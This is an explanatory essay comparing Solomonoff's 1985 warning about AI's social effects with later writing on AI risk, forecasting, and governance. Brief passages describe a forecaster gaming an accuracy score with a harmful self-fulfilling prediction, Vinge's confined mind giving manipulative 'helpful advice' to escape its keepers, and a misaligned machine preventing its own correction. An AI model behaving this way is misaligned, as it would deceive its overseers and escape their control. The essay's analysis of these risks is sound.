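A self-confirming prediction ("self-conforming" in the transcription of Solomonoff's paper) becomes true because someone published it. The standard example is a run on a bank, which the sociologist Robert Merton used in 1948. A sound bank has lent out most of its deposits and keeps enough cash for an ordinary week. If a trusted forecaster announces that 5% of customers will withdraw their money, the others see no reason to hurry, and only 5% withdraw. If the forecaster announces that everyone will withdraw, each customer tries to withdraw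 first, and the bank fails, ruining people. Both forecasts are correct once published.

Solomonoff imagined a choice between two predictions, one under which many people would be hurt and another under which nobody would be. He saw that accuracy could not settle the choice, so he wanted either to give the predictor "ethical guidelines" or to have a human intermediary decide which prediction to publish.

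Rewarding the machine for accuracy could make things worse. In a model from *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022), the true probability of an event moves part of the way towards the forecast. Suppose a bank has a 70% chance of failing and the probability moves 80% of the way to the forecast. The table gives the expected squared error, a common measure in which lower is better.

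| Announced chance of failure | Resulting chance of failure | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 14% | 0.14 |
| 70% | 70% | 0.21 |
| 100% | 94% | 0.06 |

The honest forecast gets the worst score of the three. A machine designed only to score well would announce that the bank was certain to fail, making failure almost certain. Announcing 0% would probably save the bank, but the forecast would be false, since the chance of failure would still be 14%. Solomonoff's guidelines would have to cover this case too, although he discussed only choices between correct predictions.

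Whoever writes the guidelines or acts as the intermediary gains a power that is hard to check. If the intermediary publishes the harmful forecast, the bank fails as predicted, and the forecast looks sound. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish learning what people will do from steering them towards behaviour that suits the forecaster. They define "performative power" as the most that a company could change people's behaviour, on average, by changing its algorithm. A forecaster with competitors usually has less of this power, as Morgenstern had already noticed. But the first owner of Solomonoff's enlarged research community might have no serious competitor in forecasting.

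The intermediary also has to keep the public's trust. If people suspect that the intermediary would reassure them even about a bank that was certain to fail, they will ignore the reassurance and it will no longer be self-confirming. An intermediary who chose only among correct forecasts could avoid this problem. Customers who knew this rule could safely believe good news, but the intermediary would have to announce some disasters that false reassurance might have postponed.

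### How well machines forecast in 2026

On questions with clear answers, AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people. In September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest on a wide range of events, for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). Metaculus, the forecasting website that runs the cup, also compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals won by only 0.26 points per question. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points.

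Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot. Most bots were much worse than the top ten, and a team of all 274 lost to the professionals by 12 points per question. ForecastBench, a separate test, found in July 2026 that AI models had probably caught up with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting contests. But the human forecasts in that comparison dated from 2024.

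The contests test something easier than what Solomonoff wanted. Metaculus scored its bots in spring 2026 on 297 questions about events that would be settled by May, so the forecasts could soon be checked. Predicting the results of a policy requires comparing what happens if the government adopts it with what happens if it does not. Only one of these will occur, and nobody can score the forecast for the other. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, lists such conditional forecasts first among the remaining challenges for AI. His example is how a Democratic election win would affect the chances of a stock market crash.

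Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead. Governments close schools mainly in severe epidemics, so a forecaster may correctly expect more deaths if the schools close than if they stay open, even though closing them saves lives. A minister who took that difference to be the effect of closing the schools would wrongly keep them open.

Experiments avoid this problem because researchers decide at random who gets which treatment. In 2024 Luke Hewitt and colleagues asked the language model GPT-4 to predict the results of 70 American survey experiments. Its predictions correlated with the measured effects at 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect match. This result is the best sign so far that Solomonoff's second remedy could work. But most of those experiments tested how people respond to a short text, and a new technology may change a society over decades in ways that no past experiment resembles.

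### What Solomonoff asked for

Neither the transcribed text of the 1985 paper nor the journal's abstract contains a call for a public inquiry, a law, a new institution or a pause. Readers nonetheless sometimes describe the paper as a call for early study and planning, perhaps partly because Solomonoff, as a student, reportedly called for a conference on cybernetics.

His practical advice would, if anything, have brought the shock closer. He regretted that so few people were working on a general theory of AI, and he wanted the first machines of human ability to concentrate on mathematics and science, "computer science in particular", the work that drives growth in his equation. His proposals for society were the explanations, the forecasts and some ethical control over which forecasts to publish. He admitted that people might use even much better predictions unwisely. He did not say who should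 write the ethical guidelines or appoint the intermediary.

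## How the concerns compare with later writing on AI risk and governance

Eight years later, Vernor Vinge brought a similar idea to a much larger audience. Vinge was a mathematician and the novelist whose story *True Names* had been published with Minsky's warning. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), written for a NASA symposium and reprinted in a magazine, he predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end soon afterwards.

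Vinge listed thirty references, including Good and Minsky but not Solomonoff. In a parenthesis, he wrote that without superhuman minds we would get "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed", which is the subject of almost all of Solomonoff's argument about society. Vinge cited the biologist Gunther Stent for this idea and did not pursue it, because he thought superhuman minds would change the world far more than any glut.

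### How people read the paper

Solomonoff was already asking for early discussion of AI in 1967. He hoped that many intelligent people would "devote a lot of thought to these problems before they arise", because he expected AI to arrive suddenly. Dowe (2013) quotes the remark in *Algorithmic Probability and Friends*, the proceedings of a memorial conference. This direct quotation is better evidence than the story of his student conference, and it may be another reason readers take the 1985 paper for a call to plan ahead.

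In 2006, when he was 80, Solomonoff told Dartmouth's student newspaper that he worried about weapons becoming easier to make. *AI conference returns to College after 50 yrs* also reports his hopes that people would manage such dangers and that AI would help cure cancer or AIDS. The article gives these remarks only a sentence or two and doesn't explain how he thought people should manage the dangers. But the danger he described is more specific than the one in his 1985 writing, which discussed people using technology badly and did not mention people who might want to do harm.

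In a 2012 history of AI risk, Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran a research group on the subject called the Singularity Institute, quoted the paper's passage about a century of inventions but neither of its remedies. The same year, Marcus Hutter listed the paper among early writing on the singularity. AIXI, Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal intelligent agent, extends algorithmic probability, so Hutter owed a great deal to Solomonoff's theory of prediction, though not to his warning about society.

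In his chapter in the memorial volume, Hall makes the boldest claim about the paper's influence, that its equation very probably helped the name "singularity" to catch on. He gives no evidence, and Solomonoff's own term was "infinity point". The word "singularity" was also in use before the paper appeared, which weakens his claim. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam reported in 1958 that John von Neumann had used it for a point beyond which human affairs could not continue as before, and Vinge used it in *Omni* magazine in January 1983.

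Hall also revised the forecast, replacing the infinity with a jump in economic growth from about 5% a year to between 70% and 100%, probably in the 2030s or 2040s. At those rates an economy would grow as much in seven to nine years as it now does in a century. He objected that the original model uses infinite resources in a finite time. This is true of his own retelling, in which every round of improvement costs the same and the rounds keep getting shorter, but spending never rises in Solomonoff's equation.

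A more damaging revision concerns Milestone B, the general theory of problem solving. Solomonoff expected it to come before the machines, but Hall expected it to come late, because engineers had built steam engines for a century before Sadi Carnot worked out the basic principles of thermodynamics. So far Hall has been right, since companies built today's language models largely by experiment and still have no theory that predicts in detail what a new one will be able to do. Solomonoff's hope that machines would explain their inventions depended on Milestone B, so if Hall is right, machines may invent things before they can explain them.

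Hall ended with a short passage that has the same subtitle as Solomonoff's paper, "Reflections on Social Effects", but is much calmer than the original. He argued that a thousand AIs, each running a thousand times faster than a person, would in principle understand only what people could have understood after enough centuries. Knowledge would therefore grow along the same path as without AI, "but with the dates moved up". Hall found this reassuring, but he did not ask how people would adjust to the earlier dates, which Solomonoff thought were the problem.

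In *Diverse Consequences of Algorithmic Probability*, from the same volume, the computer scientist Özkural (2013) compared civilization near the infinity point to a single mind searching for solutions. Researchers who do not share results waste time repeating each other's searches, so he recommended free software licences, patent reform and, after Milestone F, perhaps shorter protection for intellectual property. In the twenty years that a patent normally lasts, Solomonoff's enlarged community would produce two thousand years' worth of inventions at the old rate, so the patent would outlive its purpose long before it expired. But Özkural wanted to make discovery more efficient, which would increase the flood of inventions that worried Solomonoff. Open publication would help people understand the inventions, but it would also help them copy the weapons.

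### Bad decisions and misaligned machines

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom influenced later writing on AI risk much more than Solomonoff did. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) introduced the subject to general readers. Yudkowsky has written that he realized how he would spend the rest of his life when he read a passage by Vernor Vinge.

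Both men see misalignment as the central danger. In Bostrom's best-known example, a machine with the goal of making paperclips turns the Earth and everyone on it into paperclips. The machine's designers must prevent this before they switch it on, because a machine much cleverer than they are would not let them correct it afterwards. Solomonoff's concern is that people will make poor use of machines that work properly. Those who decide what to do with the inventions must prevent this, and they act after the machines exist, with the machines' help. They may also get a second chance, just as a country that has spent too much on nuclear power can stop building reactors.

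If Yudkowsky and Bostrom are right, both of Solomonoff's remedies are dangerous, because people would be taking advice from a machine whose aims differ from theirs. Vinge had already described how this might go wrong. He imagined a mind locked in a house whose keepers think a million times more slowly than it does. The mind would have about 2,700 years to think for each of the keepers' days, and would eventually come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set it free. An explanation of a new technology or a forecast of a policy's effects is this kind of advice.

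Solving misalignment would not solve Solomonoff's problem, because an obedient machine that invented a cheap weapon would give it to whoever had asked for one. Bostrom discussed this danger in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019). He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn, and asked what would happen if one ball were a technology that almost anyone could use to destroy a city. Solomonoff said something similar to the student newspaper in 2006, but he hoped that people would manage. Bostrom thought they might need worldwide surveillance and much stronger global government to survive such a discovery.

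The economist Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky in 2008, is closer to Solomonoff in attributing much of the harm to the speed of change itself. He regards conflict between humans and machines as one case of a general rule that conflict between generations grows as change speeds up.

### Problems that cannot wait for better machines

The closest modern counterpart to Solomonoff's 1985 warning is *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse. They think AI will probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. Solomonoff, whom they don't cite, reasoned from a steady fall in the price of computers, while they start from the growth of research effort, which for humans is below 5% a year. The total thinking done by AI is growing more than 500 times faster than the human total, so once the two are similar in size,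 overall research effort will grow at roughly the AI rate.

In "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, like Solomonoff, ask readers to imagine the past speeded up. If the events of the century after 1925 had happened ten times faster, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. With Solomonoff's hundredfold speed-up, the crisis would have lasted about three hours, and Kennedy would have had two minutes. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if he and the others had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have chosen a much riskier course.

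The comparison is useful because it is about decisions, whereas Solomonoff's list of inventions is about understanding. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that speed is a problem because people and institutions do not speed up with the technology. If everything sped up equally, history would merely run faster. They compare the mismatch to a century of normal technical change with everyone awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. At Solomonoff's speed, people would be awake for ten minutes a day.

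MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote against a common view that everything depends on whether AI is aligned. On this view, humanity loses control for good if the machines are misaligned, and the machines will solve the remaining problems if they are aligned. Solomonoff assumed something like the second part. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that some work can wait, since there is little point in spending heavily on finding new drugs by hand if AI will soon do it far faster. But they describe several kinds of problem for which waiting would fail.

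Some problems arise before help is available. A small group might use moderately capable AI to seize a company or a country. Asking a more advanced machine to restore the old order would then be useless, because the group would control that machine too. Solomonoff's forecasts also come too late to help, since they improve most at Milestone G.

In other cases the solution is available only for a limited time. The United States and China could agree now that whichever first builds superintelligence will share the benefits and respect the other's sovereignty. Both should prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of having all of them. Once one country has won, it has no reason to sign. But the winner may also have no reason to keep a promise it made earlier. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making such a commitment credible is very hard, though they hope AI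 could help enforce it.

Some preparations also take years, however clever the machines are. Governments need time to negotiate treaties, and voters usually have to wait for the next election to replace a politician. The people in charge also need background knowledge before they can follow advice. This last delay affects Solomonoff's explanations, because a minister with no background will still need months to understand an invention, even if a machine explains it perfectly.

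MacAskill and Moorhouse do not reject Solomonoff's remedies. They want people to build AI forecasters, policy advisers and tutors for politicians before the intelligence explosion starts, and to make sure that governments can use them. They write that in 2025, British and American civil servants in sensitive jobs could not easily use the best publicly available models. They also doubt that leaders will welcome the advice, since politicians already choose many of their advisers for loyalty and shared ideology. Solomonoff raised the same doubt, but only in one sentence.

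Some later writing on AI risk is much more specific than Solomonoff was about who should act. One proposal is that computer scientists could form a union and refuse to work for companies or governments that cross certain lines. They would have to do it soon, because they lose their bargaining power once AI can do their jobs. Another proposal is to agree in advance on an alarm point, such as the moment when AI does half the work of machine learning researchers, so that people don't get used to the change step by step. Solomonoff's Milestone F is almost the same point, since it comes when artificial computer scientists match human ones, but he used it to calculate a date and did not suggest any action for when it arrived.

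### Fast research and slow institutions

By 2026, outsiders were trying to measure the acceleration that Solomonoff had calculated. In May, METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed a risk report by the AI company Anthropic. It criticized the company for overlooking the possibility that AI could substantially speed up AI research before automating it. Progress also speeds up gradually in Solomonoff's equation, as machines join the human researchers. METR also found that Anthropic's survey on the use of its models was weak evidence about the risk, partly because of the sample size and how the questions were asked.

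METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. This is a problem for an alarm point like the one MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest, because someone has to judge how much of the research AI is doing, and the people closest to the work may misjudge it. An outside evaluator could make that judgment instead, and METR published an independent assessment of the acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026.

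Even after an accurate warning, institutions would still be bound by their own timetables. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the Pfizer-BioNTech Covid vaccine. American regulators held a key meeting on its emergency approval almost a month after the results of the final trials came out, possibly because the rules require at least 15 days' public notice of such meetings. In a month, Solomonoff's enlarged community would produce as many inventions as would have taken about eight years at the old rate.

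### Slowing the machines down or helping people keep up

MacAskill and Moorhouse also look for ways to slow the explosion, so that governments have more time to react. A leading country and its allies might get far enough ahead to go carefully through the period of fastest change. They might persuade their rivals to accept this by promising them a share of the power and benefits afterwards. Governments could also pass rules that make sense anyway, such as compulsory tests for misalignment and dangerous abilities before a company releases a model.

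These proposals would slow the arrival of new abilities, whereas Solomonoff wanted to help society absorb them faster. If inventions came a hundred times faster and good explanations let people understand each one in a tenth of the time, the flow would still have to slow tenfold for people to keep up. The two approaches therefore work better together. But a few months of testing would mainly help the people who test the model, and the public would need far longer to learn what a year's inventions will do.

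In Solomonoff's equation, a limit on spending gives society more time to prepare, while a delay at every step slows the most dangerous stretch of growth. Cutting the budget to a tenth of his main case postpones the infinity point by about ten years, but the research community still takes only about a year to grow from 10 to 100 times its original size, because by then the machines' own research is driving the growth. Compulsory testing can be roughly represented by adding 90 days to every halving of the price of computing. Hardly anyone would notice the delay at first, when a halving takes four years, but the growth from 10 to 100 times would take about two years instead of one.

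MacAskill and Moorhouse also consider the opposite approach, starting the intelligence explosion sooner. Researchers would use up some of the possible software improvements early, leaving fewer for the period of fastest change. Solomonoff's advice to put more people to work on a general theory would have had this effect, though he did not give this reason for it. His equation does not support the idea, because in it the improvements never run out.

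Compulsory testing also has a drawback, because large companies can afford it more easily than small ones. If only two or three companies can meet the requirements, they will own the enlarged research community. MacAskill and Moorhouse count such concentrations of power among the main dangers.

An older objection to restricting AI is that rivals will go ahead anyway. Vinge argued in 1993 that every advance in automation brings such a large economic and military advantage that a law against such machines merely ensures that someone else gets them first. MacAskill and Moorhouse likewise think that rules such as compulsory testing would probably need international agreement, or they would favour the countries that ignored them. Solomonoff's explanations and forecasts need no treaty, since one country can use them whatever its rivals do, but his rule against using technology that nobody understands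 would need a treaty as much as compulsory testing does.
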